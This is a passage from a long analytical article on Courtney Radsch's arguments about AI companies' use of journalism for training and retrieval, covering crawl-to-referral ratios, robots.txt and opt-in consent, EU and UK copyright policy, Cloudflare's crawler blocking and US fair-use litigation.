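# Courtney Radsch on data rights, copyright and consent for AI training

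## Who Radsch is and why they call AI training uncompensated extraction

Courtney Radsch is a journalist, scholar and advocate who argues that AI companies built their products on journalism and other creative work without asking or paying for it. Radsch has reported from the United States and the Middle East, worked on freedom of expression in the Arab region for UNESCO, and led advocacy at the Committee to Protect Journalists, a press freedom group, according to the Open Markets Institute's staff profile, *Courtney C. Radsch*. Before turning to AI, Radsch studied how search engines and social networks could be made to pay for news in *Making Big Tech Pay for the News They Use*, which covered taxes on digital advertising, more bargaining power for publishers, and changes to copyright. Governments and publishers in Australia, Brazil, Canada, India and South Africa have consulted Radsch on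 such measures, according to Radsch's 2024 statement to a US Senate subcommittee, *Submission for the Record from Dr. Courtney Radsch*.

Radsch now directs the Center for Media and Digital Governance at the Open Markets Institute, a Washington think tank that campaigns against monopoly. The centre was called the Center for Journalism and Liberty until May 2026, and most of the work discussed here appeared under that name. The Knight Foundation, a large funder of journalism, paid to set it up. The institute accepts no corporate sponsorship and is funded by foundations and individuals, several of them anonymous (Open Markets Institute, 2021). Radsch is also a nonresident fellow at the Brookings Institution, which counts Google and Microsoft among its general donors. In keeping with the institute's focus on monopoly, Radsch treats AI's use of news as a problem of market power at least as much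 as one of copyright. *Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) argued that dominant firms draw their advantage from layers of data across many markets and stages of development, more than from any one dataset.

### Training, retrieval and copyright

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, learns by predicting text. Its developers collect an enormous quantity of writing, called training data, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside the model after each prediction. The model's information about the world ends roughly when its developers stopped collecting the data.

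Retrieval is a way around that limit. When someone asks a question, the system searches for current documents and adds them to the model's input with the question. The model then uses both to write an answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A chatbot that can discuss this morning's election result is almost certainly using it.

Both processes depend on crawlers, programs that automatically visit web pages and copy what they find. Search engines have used them for decades to build their indexes. Copyright is the author's or publisher's legal right to control copying of a work, and a licence is permission to copy it, usually for a fee. Copyright has exceptions, and many lawsuits are about whether AI training falls under one of them.

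### The extraction argument

Radsch's argument is roughly that AI companies took news, an important input to AI, without permission or payment. The products they made with it answer people's questions directly, so fewer people visit publishers' sites, and publishers lose advertising and subscription revenue. Value therefore moves from the organisations that pay for reporting to the firms that own the models. Because reporting costs money, Radsch argues, this loss will eventually shrink the supply of new reporting, which AI also needs.

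In the Senate statement, Radsch argued that generative AI rests on "other people's content", adapting the title of *Other People's Money*, a 1914 book on financial monopoly by the later Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis. The complaint is partly about fairness between suppliers. In an interview published as The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Licensing Markets and Platform Power* (2026), Radsch said that AI companies spend billions on chips, energy, staff, land and water but treat other people's writing as the one input that should be free.

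In Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), Radsch illustrates how value moves with the example of a local reporter who finishes a story about the school board. By morning, an AI system may have crawled the story and used its facts to answer a reader who never visits the newspaper's site. Radsch calls the wider pattern "content cannibalization", in which AI products reduce the income that pays for the material they use. The piece summarises a longer report by Radsch and Karina Montoya, a colleague at the Open Markets Institute. In the institute's press release for that report, *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating*, Radsch compares AI to a parasite that may kill its host.

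Hardly anyone disputes that AI companies took journalism to train their models, though the companies deny that they needed permission. Radsch's 2024 brief *What Is the Value of Journalism to AI?* quotes Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, as saying that today's general-purpose tools could not exist if training required licences. "Uncompensated" no longer describes every case, since by spring 2026 OpenAI had agreements with about 35 publishers, a tiny minority of the world's newsrooms. The premises about how much news matters and where the readers went need more support.

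### How much of a model comes from news

The figure Radsch repeats most often is that news sites make up half of the top ten sources in a Google dataset used to train well-known models. It appears in the Senate statement, the 2024 brief and a magazine article from the same year, *The Battle Over Using Journalism to Build AI Models is Just Starting*. The brief links the figure to a 2023 *Washington Post* analysis. The dataset was the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, a filtered copy of part of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages.

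The figure is accurate, but it makes news sound like a larger share of the dataset than it is. C4 draws on millions of sites, so even those near the top supply little of the text. The *New York Times*, ranked fourth, supplied less than a tenth of one percent of the tokens. News and media together came to 13 percent, which Radsch also reports. That is a substantial share, and the third-largest category, but it is much less than "half of the top ten" suggests. C4 is also old, and leading developers disclose very little about what they use now. Radsch rightly complains about this lack of disclosure, which leaves both sides arguing from outdated numbers.

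A source's share of the training text also doesn't measure how much it contributes to the model. Radsch argues that news is high-quality training data because it is edited, factual, varied in style, full of quotation and regularly refreshed, so a token of it may improve a model more than a token of junk. This is plausible, but the copyright scholar Matthew Sag argues that in a training set of a trillion tokens, the marginal contribution of any single work is approximately zero. By that reasoning, removing one newspaper would make no noticeable difference. Enders Analysis (2024), a media research firm, likewise advised publishers that some news may matter for training but not all of their content will.

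Both could be right, since each newspaper can be dispensable even if newspapers as a whole are not. The way to find out is to train the same model with and without the material, as Javier de la Rosa and colleagues (2024) did for Norwegian in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*. Adding newspapers and books tended to improve the models' scores, while adding fiction seemed to lower them. This is about the best support Radsch's first premise has, although Norwegian has far less text online than English, so its newspapers may matter more. However, in *The Common Pile v0.1*, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues (2025) trained an English model only on public-domain and openly licensed text, and it performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size, which were well behind the leading models by then. News probably helps, but no one has measured how much it helps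 a leading model, and Radsch's word in the brief, "indispensable", goes beyond the evidence for training.

### Pages taken and readers sent back

Publishers tolerated search crawlers because search engines sent them readers in return for copying their pages into an index. To show how much worse this trade has become for publishers, Radsch uses the crawl-to-referral ratio, the number of pages a company's crawlers fetch for each reader its products send to a site. On the call with The Capitol Forum, Radsch put the ratio at 2 to 1 for Google when it started, perhaps 13 or 16 to 1 for Google now, 369 to 1 for the AI search company Perplexity, and as high as 73,000 to 1 for Anthropic.

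These numbers come from different sources. The Anthropic figure looks like Cloudflare's. Radsch estimates that Cloudflare handles around a fifth of the world's internet traffic, so it sees a lot of crawling, but it also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells tools for blocking crawlers and charging them. Cloudflare's *The crawl before the fall… of referrals* put Anthropic at 70,900 to 1 for one week in June 2025. The Perplexity figure matches one for the first quarter of 2025 from TollBit, a startup that runs a licensing marketplace. TollBit's own figure for Anthropic in that quarter was 8,692 to 1. Radsch's comparison therefore mixes two sources whose figures for Anthropic differ by a factor of about eight.

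The 2-to-1 figure for early Google is the hardest to date. It probably describes Google around 2015, although Radsch places it at the turn of the century. Cloudflare did not launch until 2010, and its comparison of AI firms with "the Google of old" covered the previous ten years. Cloudflare said that getting a visitor from Anthropic was 30,000 times harder than from that older Google, which implies a baseline of about two pages per visitor. If the later date is right, the old bargain lasted longer than Radsch's account suggests and broke down faster.

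The ratio also counts pages crawled for training, which doesn't refer visitors to any site. Training accounted for roughly 80 percent of AI crawling over the year to August 2025, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. A company that trains a lot and runs a small search product will therefore have a very high ratio even if its search product includes many links. In the same week that Anthropic's ratio was 70,900 to 1, the ratio for Mistral, a French AI company, was 0.1 to 1, meaning that it sent ten visitors for each page it fetched. Cloudflare also misses visits from Claude's own app, because they carry no label showing where the reader came from. The headline ratios cover the whole web, and the gap between companies was much narrower when Cloudflare looked only at news and publishing sites in August 2025.

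The numbers also change a lot. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* tracks Anthropic's ratio through the first half of 2025. AI World's *Internet crawlers should give and take, by now they mostly take* (2026) and SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026) use Cloudflare's data to give later figures.

| Period | Pages Anthropic fetched per visitor sent | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 286,000 | Cloudflare |
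| February 2025 (peak) | over 600,000 | AI World |
| June 19–26, 2025 | 70,900 | Cloudflare |
| July 2025 | 38,000 | Cloudflare |
| June 2026 | below 2,000 | AI World |
| October 2026 | 484 | SEOmator |

The 73,000 to 1 ratio that Radsch cited in May 2026 was about a year old, and the ratio by then was probably in the low thousands. Perplexity's ratio rose instead, from 111 to 1 in January 2026 to 4,049 to 1 in October. All of these ratios are still far worse for publishers than any recorded for Google's search crawler, so Radsch's point holds in that sense. But the ratio is a poor measure of how much anyone owes, because it can fall by a factor of more than a hundred in sixteen months for reasons that include how apps label their links.

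Better evidence comes from data on readers themselves. Price (2026), in *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace*, a summary of the report for a publishers' trade body, gives TollBit's click-through rates, the share of people shown a link who follow it. During 2025 the rate from AI products fell from 8.8 to 1.3 percent for publishers with licensing deals and from 0.8 to 0.27 percent for those without. AI products supplied 0.04 percent of publishers' outside referrals. These figures show that chatbots send publishers almost no readers, but not how many chatbot users would otherwise have visited. Google's referrals matter more for that question, because Google is still the source of most referrals and now puts AI summaries above its links. Cloudflare found that Google's referrals to news sites were about 9 percent lower in March 2025 than in January, which is a real drop but over a very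 short period. Some of the habit of not clicking is also older than chatbots. The 2024 brief cites a 2022 study in which half of all Google searches ended without a click.

The Capitol Forum's interviewer, citing the report, put publishers' annual loss at $2 billion. Radsch agreed, describing the number as "industry estimates" that set lost referrals against digital advertising, but did not say whose estimates they were or what they assumed about readers who would have stayed away regardless. The figure is best read as a rough order of magnitude. It also estimates harm to publishers rather than their contribution to AI. A publisher could supply text that improves a model without losing any readers, or lose half its traffic to summaries of its rivals' work. Radsch recognizes this and warns publishers against using lost referrals as the measure, because search companies set it and it leaves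 out most of what news does for AI.

### Three stages of value

The 2024 brief offers a replacement. It divides the life of an AI system into stages and asks what news contributes at each.

Building a foundation model, the large general model that products are built on, requires years of archived articles with their dates, captions and translations. Developers improve a model by training it further for particular tasks, such as summarising. Radsch argues that small amounts of carefully edited text can be worth more for this than a lot of poor text. Applications such as search, chatbots and business tools use retrieval, so they draw on today's news as well as the archive. Radsch suggested different prices for different uses, with training licences perhaps costing more than access on demand, and breaking or local news priced for the search products that need it. The worry in 2024 was that publishers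 would focus on training and overlook the other uses.

By 2026, publishers had largely given up on being paid for training, expecting years of litigation and a likely defeat, and were selling access for retrieval instead. Radsch objects that training and retrieval are layers of "the same value stack". Retrieval fetches an article, but a model has to read it and write the answer, and the model learned to do that partly from articles nobody paid for. Radsch says that charging only for the fetched article treats the articles used in training as a donation. In a legal version of the argument, each answer is a new use of the training material.

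This is sound advice for a negotiator, because a publisher that signs away old claims for the price of new access may be selling the larger asset without noticing. The economic argument is weaker. Retrieval fails without a trained model, but it also fails without chips and electricity, and needing every part doesn't determine how to divide the revenue among them. The share owed to news would still depend on how much worse the model would be without it, which hasn't been measured. Sag, who opposes licensing for training, accepts that there is a plausible case for licensing when a system quotes or closely paraphrases something it has just fetched. Enders Analysis also thought publishers' bargaining position was strongest on up-to-date material. A publisher might reasonably price its claim over retrieval separately from its weaker claim over training.

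### Whether AI needs fresh reporting

Radsch argues that publishers have leverage because AI models need a constant stream of good human-made information. Models "become useless" without it, Radsch wrote in an October 2024 *Washington Monthly* essay quoted in the Open Markets Institute's *AI Needs Us More Than We Need It*.

Part of the worry behind this is model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, whose paper the 2024 brief links to, trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained a second on the first one's output, and kept repeating the process. Unusual material disappeared first. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. The test was severe because each generation's text replaced the last. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original text in every round, the damage was minor. Matthias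 Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that adding machine-made text to the human text, rather than replacing the human text with it, avoided the collapse. Developers still have the web text they copied before 2023, and they can filter what they have added since.

Radsch made the danger seem more imminent by citing a forecast, attributed to the EU's police agency Europol, that more than 90 percent of internet content would be AI-generated by 2026. The brief links to a data-centre trade body's news page, which credits the forecast to "AI experts". Europol did publish the number in a 2022 report on deepfakes, but as an outside estimate of what might happen. With 2026 almost over, no reliable count supports the forecast, so it should not be used as evidence. Cloudflare finds that automated systems make 57.5 percent of requests for web content, but that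 figure measures who fetches pages, not who wrote them.

Models have also improved enormously since 2024 rather than decayed, most of all in mathematics and programming. Developers can check proofs with a proof checker and programs with a set of tests, so they can have models attempt millions of problems and train them on the attempts that pass. This training depends very little on fresh newspaper articles, so the word "useless" in Radsch's claim was wrong for these skills.

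Current events are different because no amount of computation will reveal how the school board voted last night if nobody went to the meeting. As Radsch argues on the Capitol Forum call, many facts about a war or a town aren't available to anyone until a reporter has observed them, sometimes at great expense. A model can summarise the report, translate it or check it against others, but a reporter has to write it first. Still, the need for a constant stream of new reporting is a little narrower than this implies. Miso.ai, a startup that builds answer tools for publishers, told Radsch that 80 percent of its answers drew on material more than 30 days old. This suggests that archives are valuable, but it weakens publishers' leverage because AI companies have already copied many of them.

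It is also uncertain whether AI will be what shrinks the supply of reporting. Radsch cites a European Parliament study that found creators tend to produce less when they learn that AI companies have used their work without paying, which is plausible. But American newspapers were in trouble long before ChatGPT. By Radsch's own account, the country lost a third of its newspapers and two-thirds of its newspaper journalists over nearly two decades, mostly to the collapse of print advertising and to Google and Facebook. AI is probably making that decline worse.

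Radsch doubts that self-interest would lead AI companies to pay for reporting, even if they need it. This argument is stronger than the rhetoric about uselessness. If one company's money keeps a newspaper alive, every other company can still crawl its stories, so each does best by letting another pay. The shortage of reporting would also show up first on subjects where few users would notice a wrong answer, such as county budgets and small courts, long before it hurt any company's sales.

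## Consent and data rights: why Radsch wants opt-in

Radsch wants publishers and creators to have four rights when AI companies use their work: to know about the use, refuse it, receive credit for it and receive payment. The rights depend on each other. A newspaper that can't find out whether a company copied its archive can't object or ask for payment, and if it can't refuse, it has little bargaining power. Since January 2025, Radsch's writing on consent has mostly been about the right to refuse and whether the company or the owner must act first. Under opt-in, a company needs permission before it copies anything, while under opt-out, which is roughly how the web works now, it may copy until the owner objects.

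### The limits of robots.txt

Website owners object mainly through robots.txt, a small text file at a standard address on their site. Each entry names a crawler, such as Google's Googlebot or OpenAI's GPTBot, and lists the parts of the site the crawler should stay out of. A compliant crawler reads the file first and skips those parts.

Radsch's most basic complaint is that compliance is voluntary, so a crawler that ignores the file gets the page anyway. In Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* (2025), Radsch also objected that an entry can only allow or forbid a crawler, not limit what its operator does with the pages. A publisher might want to let a company index its stories for search but not train a model on them, and the file can't express that if one crawler does both.

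This is only partly true of Google. As Digiday explains, a site can use robots.txt to refuse Google-Extended, which covers the training of Google's models, and still appear in search. But Google-Extended doesn't control AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search links. A site that blocks the crawling behind them also blocks the crawling for search. In *Layered Data, Layered Power*, Radsch calls this a "coercive choice", because Google has upwards of 85 percent of general search in many countries. Cloudflare's *Google’s AI advantage* reported that almost no website blocks Googlebot entirely. Radsch adds that site owners fear Google would lower their ranking if they blocked its AI crawling, and that no rule forbids Google from doing so. The fear is understandable, but it isn't evidence that Google does this. On June 3, 2026, Britain's competition authority ordered Google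 to give publishers working controls over AI Overviews, according to TollBit's *Two governments, one message* (2026).

Owners also have to know which crawlers to name. Radsch mentions Dark Visitors, a website that lists hundreds of known bots. It used to keep site owners up to date for free but now charges. Some bots also hide their identity. When TollBit ran commercial scraping services against 30 publishers' sites, none of the services read robots.txt, and all of them posed as an ordinary Chrome browser. Some AI companies also argue that an agent fetching a page for a user is acting as that user, so robots.txt doesn't apply to it. On the call with The Capitol Forum, Radsch rejected this argument because the company supplies the agent and earns money from it.

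How often bots ignore the file is harder to establish. In 2026 the Open Markets Institute said that the rate at which AI bots bypass such restrictions had quadrupled "in the past six months", from 3.3 to 12.9 percent. The figures come from TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) and were about a year old by then. They also cover a single quarter, from the end of 2024 to the start of 2025. TollBit (2025) reports a rate of 13.26 percent for the next quarter, so the rate had mostly stopped rising.

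The figure seems to be a share of all requests from AI bots, including requests for pages that nobody had closed to them. It could rise because bots behaved worse or because more sites added prohibitions, as publishers were doing at the time. It also doesn't show how often a bot obeys when a site tells it to stay out. TollBit sells a paywall for bots, so it has an interest in the answer, but Kim, Bock and colleagues independently reached a compatible conclusion in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), finding that scrapers obey some instructions and disregard others. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) gives a figure for the first half of 2026, but it covers agents that fetch pages for retrieval and is too different to extend the series. Radsch is right that robots.txt doesn't reliably keep bots out, though the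 quoted trend is weak support for that claim.

### The argument for opt-in

Radsch's 2025 essay starts from copyright's usual rule that copying needs permission. Putting an article online for people to read doesn't change that, so Radsch argues that AI companies should have to ask too. Radsch is right about ordinary copying, but the rule doesn't determine whether training falls under an exception, such as fair use in the United States.

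The argument about burden is better. Radsch quotes Mark Nottingham, a long-time participant in the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Nottingham argues that an owner has the same legal power under opt-out as under opt-in, but now has to act to use it, which he calls "a significant practical shift in power". A freelance photographer whose pictures appear on fifty clients' websites controls none of those sites' robots.txt files. Objecting also doesn't affect copies that a company has already made. Since most owners will probably do nothing under either rule, the default determines what happens to most of the web. Opt-in therefore has a drawback too, because it treats the silence of people who wouldn't mind as a refusal.

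Radsch cites the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, as a precedent. The essay overstates the law when it describes the GDPR as requiring users to opt in to data collection, because consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data. Another, "legitimate interests", lets a company proceed without consent, though people keep a right to object. *Layered Data, Layered Power* includes an example that doesn't fit the essay's description. After complaints under EU privacy law, Meta gave Europeans a way to opt out of AI training on their posts. The GDPR is a poor model for opt-in, though it does show that lawmakers can restrict a profitable use of data without destroying the industry.

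YouTube's Content ID, which matches uploaded videos against files that rights holders supply, has a similar problem. Radsch credits the system to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, and treats it as proof that legal pressure produces the necessary technology. The Act didn't require such a system, though the threat of liability surely encouraged it. More importantly, the Act made platforms remove infringing material after a complaint, so rights holders still had to object. Content ID is good evidence that a company can recognise copyrighted work at enormous scale, but it was developed under a form of opt-out.

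The usual objection to opt-in is that nobody could carry it out across the whole web. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta paid for, treats the need to license every piece of content as a major barrier to AI development. Radsch replies that the companies can afford it, citing an estimate that they had spent about $1 billion on content licences, or 0.1 percent of their expected spending on AI. But they would still have to find millions of owners, many of whom will never reply. Radsch accepts a version of this objection, and told The Capitol Forum that separate deals between every publisher and every AI company are "not scalable".

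By June 2026 Radsch had qualified this position. In the later essay for Brookings, Radsch wrote that explicit consent must come first "in the absence of a statutory framework". The "optimal" arrangement would be a statutory licence, under which the law permits the use in return for a set payment and publishers can leave if they prefer their own terms. This is a paid opt-out system, so opt-in looks like Radsch's fallback until a law makes AI companies pay. This position is more practical than the one in the 2025 essay, but it is hard to reconcile with that essay's complaint that opt-out "turns copyright on its head", because accepting a paid opt-out implies that the main objection to existing opt-outs is the lack of payment.

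### What the EU rule permits

The best-known free opt-out is Article 4 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive. It lets anyone copy works they have lawful access to for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. The main condition is that the rights holder has not "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for material online. Article 4 allows commercial use, so Radsch was wrong to tell The Capitol Forum in May 2026 that the EU's exception for text and data mining "does not allow for commercial use".

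Radsch may have been thinking of Article 3, which covers scientific research by research organisations and heritage institutions and gives owners no opt-out. Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open source AI development in the European Union* (2026) names commercial companies as the most prominent users of Article 4, and Radsch's own 2025 essay described the EU system as an opt-out. A publisher that made the same mistake and believed commercial mining was already illegal might never reserve its rights, and would then lose the protection that Article 4 offers.

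The directive predates the generative AI boom, and in July 2026 a case on how to interpret Article 4 was still pending at the EU's Court of Justice. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for honouring reservations made under Article 4, which implies that the article is relevant to AI training.

Almost everyone agrees that the opt-out works badly, but they disagree about whether to repair or replace it. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the European Commission, says that there is no agreed standard for reserving rights and that AI developers don't respect existing tools such as robots.txt. It proposes a standard and an EU-wide registry. Creative Commons writes free licences for sharing creative work, so it isn't a natural ally of publishers who want to restrict access. Biga, who defends the opt-out as a compromise, also thinks it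 needs clear criteria and standard machine-readable signals.

Biga argues that creators keep their rights over what a model produces, so the law doesn't have to protect them at the training stage. ITIF's *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026) similarly favours action against harmful outputs over mandatory licences for training. Action against outputs would help a novelist whose paragraphs a chatbot reproduced, but it would do much less for Radsch's local reporter, because copyright doesn't protect facts and an AI product can report the school board's vote in new sentences. A right to payment for that reporter would have to come from a claim over the copying done for training, or from a rule outside copyright.

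### Britain drops its opt-out

Britain came close to adopting a version of the EU rule. In December 2024 the government opened a consultation with four options: leave the law unchanged, require licences in all cases, allow data mining without an opt-out, or allow it with an opt-out and transparency measures. It preferred the last. While the consultation was open, Radsch criticised the proposal as an attempt to follow in the EU's "ill-fated footsteps".

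The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 11,520 responses, most of them from rights holders and the creative industries. Only 3 percent favoured the opt-out, according to Out-Law News' *Drop plans for AI-related copyright exception, UK ministers urged* (2026). That percentage is a poor guide to public opinion, since many respondents used template letters from campaigners. The proposal also had critics on the other side, who thought it was more restrictive than the law in competing countries.

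On March 6, 2026, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026). It recommended that the government rule out a commercial text and data mining exception with an opt-out and put licensing first. It also wanted developers to disclose more about their training data than the high-level summaries the EU requires, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026) explains. Radsch welcomed this as formal parliamentary backing for consent but noted that the recommendations are not binding.

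Twelve days later the government said the opt-out was no longer its preferred option. It didn't choose another, and promised to gather more evidence before changing the law. By October it still hadn't said what regulation it intended. In the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), the committee chair Caroline Dinenage asked which minister was now responsible for the subject and when the government would publish its promised review of how creators can control their work online.

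For Radsch this is a defensive victory, since Britain hasn't weakened its law or made it easier to enforce. The government also expects most training to happen in the countries with the most permissive rules, which would limit what a strict British law could achieve by itself. The idea also persists outside Britain. International Business Times UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) describes a leaked Australian plan for an opt-out.

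### Cloudflare's default block

In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers on new domains unless the owner allows them. It can do this because its servers sit between many websites and their visitors, so it can refuse a crawler's request for a page. Radsch (2025), in *Cloudflare Wades into the Battle Over AI Consent and Compensation*, called this effectively an opt-in system and wrote that Cloudflare "did in weeks what policymakers have been debating for years".

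How much Cloudflare's block on AI bots helps a small newspaper depends on how its website is set up. A weekly that set up a new domain with Cloudflare after the change gets the block automatically, while an existing customer has to switch it on. A paper that uses another provider doesn't get it unless its publishing platform passes it along, as Radsch hoped Automattic, the owner of WordPress, might do. The block can lower hosting costs, which are a real concern given how heavy bot traffic can be. Radsch cites a sports site that reportedly had 13 million visits a month from AI bots and 600 from people. The block can't bring back lost readers, and a paper that wants readers from Google still has to let Googlebot in.

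In September 2025 Cloudflare added content signals, extra lines in robots.txt that let an owner permit search indexing while refusing AI training. This partly answers Radsch's complaint that the file can't separate uses, but a signal is only a request. In *AI and the Future of Independent Journalism*, Radsch (2026) points out that the system depends on companies declaring honestly what their crawlers are for, and on Cloudflare being able to tell bots from people. AI agents that browse like people are making bots harder to detect.

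Radsch worries more about Cloudflare itself, which decides which bots to block and also runs a marketplace where AI companies pay for access. It could favour its own customers or shut out publishers whose sites don't meet its technical requirements. Radsch compares this with Google's advertising exchange, which small publishers welcomed until Google dominated the market. *Layered Data, Layered Power* calls this kind of control governance power over data flows, meaning the ability to decide who gets data and on what terms without owning it. Radsch would require companies like Cloudflare to publish their rules, ban them from discriminating or retaliating, and have public bodies support an open standard that any provider could use.

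Luke Hogg and Tim Hwang, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, share most of this worry but are much less pleased with the block. In *Cloudflare’s Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* (2025), they argue that the block closes pages to archives, researchers and new search engines as well as to large AI companies, and that small sites may vanish from future datasets because nobody will negotiate with them. They too want an open standard that lets owners allow some uses and refuse others. Their main disagreement with Radsch is over what should happen until that standard exists. She accepts private blocking as a useful stopgap, while they think it will prevent publishers and AI companies from working out better terms.

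### Who else opt-in would restrict

Archives have reasons both to oppose opt-in and to support it. They need to crawl other people's pages, but *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline* found that bots disrupt many online heritage collections and that AI scrapers largely ignore robots.txt. An exception for research and preservation, like the EU's Article 3, would deal with much of the problem if site owners could reliably identify the crawlers that qualify.

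An opt-in rule could put small AI companies at a disadvantage. Radsch's framework in *Layered Data, Layered Power* sorts the data used in AI into four kinds: what a company collects from its own products and users, what it licenses, what it takes from the open web, and what its models generate. An opt-in rule for the open web would mainly restrict the third kind. Google would still have YouTube and its search records, and Meta would still have its users' posts. Both would also keep whatever their models had learned from earlier scraping, unless a court intervened. A newcomer would have none of this. Radsch recognises the problem and suggests lighter rules for companies below a certain size, similar to the way the EU places special duties on very large online platforms. But if consent is a right that belongs to the author, it is hard to see why a small company should be free to ignore it.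 A size threshold makes more sense for deciding who pays and how much.

The public, which uses chatbots to find things out, also has a stake. In papers from 2024, Radsch warned that removing news from AI systems would harm the public. The 2025 essay kept some of that concern, saying that growing restrictions on data undermine the safety and viability of future AI systems. But it also cited those restrictions as evidence that publishers don't consent, and recommended a rule that would produce more of them. Since then, Radsch has placed more emphasis on the leverage that blocking gives publishers. The two views are compatible if blocking leads fairly quickly to paid access. If AI companies do without the blocked material instead, chatbots give worse answers and newsrooms still go unpaid.

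Radsch's view of copyright has changed more. In 2023 Radsch argued that people can use copyright to censor. Under a notice-and-takedown system like the American one, someone who dislikes an article can falsely claim to own part of it, and a platform that wants to avoid liability has a reason to remove the article before checking the claim. On the Capitol Forum call, Radsch said that making the case for copyright "feels odd" to someone from digital rights activism, where people have usually seen it as a barrier. Radsch now believes that copyright helped keep the web open, because publishers could put work online without giving up control of it.

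Both views can be true, but the earlier one should affect how lawmakers write an opt-in rule. A company could refuse to let AI systems copy its embarrassing documents, for example, and a government could do the same with official papers if it holds the copyright. Radsch admits the American takedown system is "imperfect". An opt-in law would need penalties for false claims and an exception for material of public importance, or it would give the people Radsch warned about in 2023 another way to suppress information.

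### Labels, names and logs

Every version of consent depends on knowing what AI companies took, and Radsch asks for that information in several forms. A "nutrition label" for a model would list the kinds of data that went into it. "Know your bot" rules would require every crawler to identify its operator and purpose. Companies would also keep logs of what they crawled and how they used it, which outsiders could audit. Companies operating in major digital markets would face penalties for evasion.

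These measures would help different people. A label could inform a customer or a regulator, but a newspaper couldn't use it to find out whether a model had trained on its archive. Crawler identification lets the newspaper block or charge a bot when it arrives. Only a detailed log could settle an argument about past copying, and companies have the most reason to resist this measure because anyone who wanted to sue them could use the log as evidence.

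Crawler identification has made the most progress. In June 2026 the New York State Senate passed a bill that would require crawlers to disclose their purpose and the company behind them, and would let news organisations sue those that hid this information. TollBit, which can charge only the bots it can identify, calls the requirement technically trivial. Creative Commons also supports identifying bots, provided there are safeguards for privacy and public-interest uses. Britain has moved more slowly on training data. Phelan petitioned Parliament for a legal duty to disclose the copyrighted works used in training, and the petition, *Protect creators' rights*, received more than 10,000 signatures. In August 2026 the government replied that it would look at best practice.

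## Fair use and the lawsuits, including New York Times v. OpenAI and Microsoft

In the United States, a newspaper's power to refuse AI training depends mostly on fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, the amount taken, and the effect on the work's potential market or value. They weigh the factors together rather than counting how many favor each side, and the first and fourth usually matter most.

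Radsch told The Capitol Forum in May 2026 that AI companies' use of other people's work is "definitely violating the first and second and fourth prong". Radsch has taught at UCLA's law school but said on the same call that they are "not a lawyer", and described the few rulings so far as ambiguous. Radsch's claim is strongest on the fourth factor and weakest on the second.

### Purpose and amount

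Under the first factor, courts ask whether a use is transformative, meaning that it gives the work a new purpose or character instead of replacing it. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that publishers write articles to engage readers, whereas the company used them to extract patterns of language and facts about the world. Two federal judges in California accepted a similar argument about books in June 2025.

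OpenAI relies heavily on the Google Books case. Google had scanned millions of books without permission so that people could search them and see short snippets, and in 2015 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, held that this was fair use. Radsch would give such cases limited weight as precedents, because a low-quality thumbnail with a link and a sentence is very different from a product that absorbs an article and returns nothing to its publisher. The ruling partly supports her argument, since the court relied on the snippets being too small to replace a book. But it binds the New York judge in the *Times* case, who can distinguish it but can't simply give it less weight.

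Publishers can cite a newer precedent in their favor, the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against the Andy Warhol Foundation. The foundation had licensed Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine. Warhol had based the portrait on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and both pictures illustrated articles about Prince. The Court held that new expression wasn't enough to excuse a commercial use with the same purpose, so the foundation needed another justification for using the photograph.

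The publishers say that OpenAI and Microsoft have no such justification. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), they argue that the companies' own experts admit the models didn't need news to generalise. This is a good argument in court, because the companies had less excuse for taking news if their models could have learned without it. But it is awkward for Radsch, who calls journalism indispensable to AI, because the companies would also have had less reason to pay much for it.

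Radsch doesn't mention the third factor, the amount taken, although the companies copied whole articles. Both California judges thought copying entire books was reasonable for training. The Google Books ruling gives more weight to how much of the work the public gets to see.

### Facts and the cost of finding them

The second fair use factor protects imaginative work more than factual work, which is a problem for news. Copyright doesn't protect facts at all. Radsch replies that reporters make sacrifices to establish facts, and some die doing it.

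The Supreme Court rejected the legal version of this argument in *Feist v. Rural* (1991). A telephone company had gathered names and numbers for its directory, and another publisher copied some of them. The court held that copyright protects original expression, selection or arrangement, but not the labour of collecting facts. Radsch's argument for paying reporters is reasonable, but it isn't valid under American copyright law.

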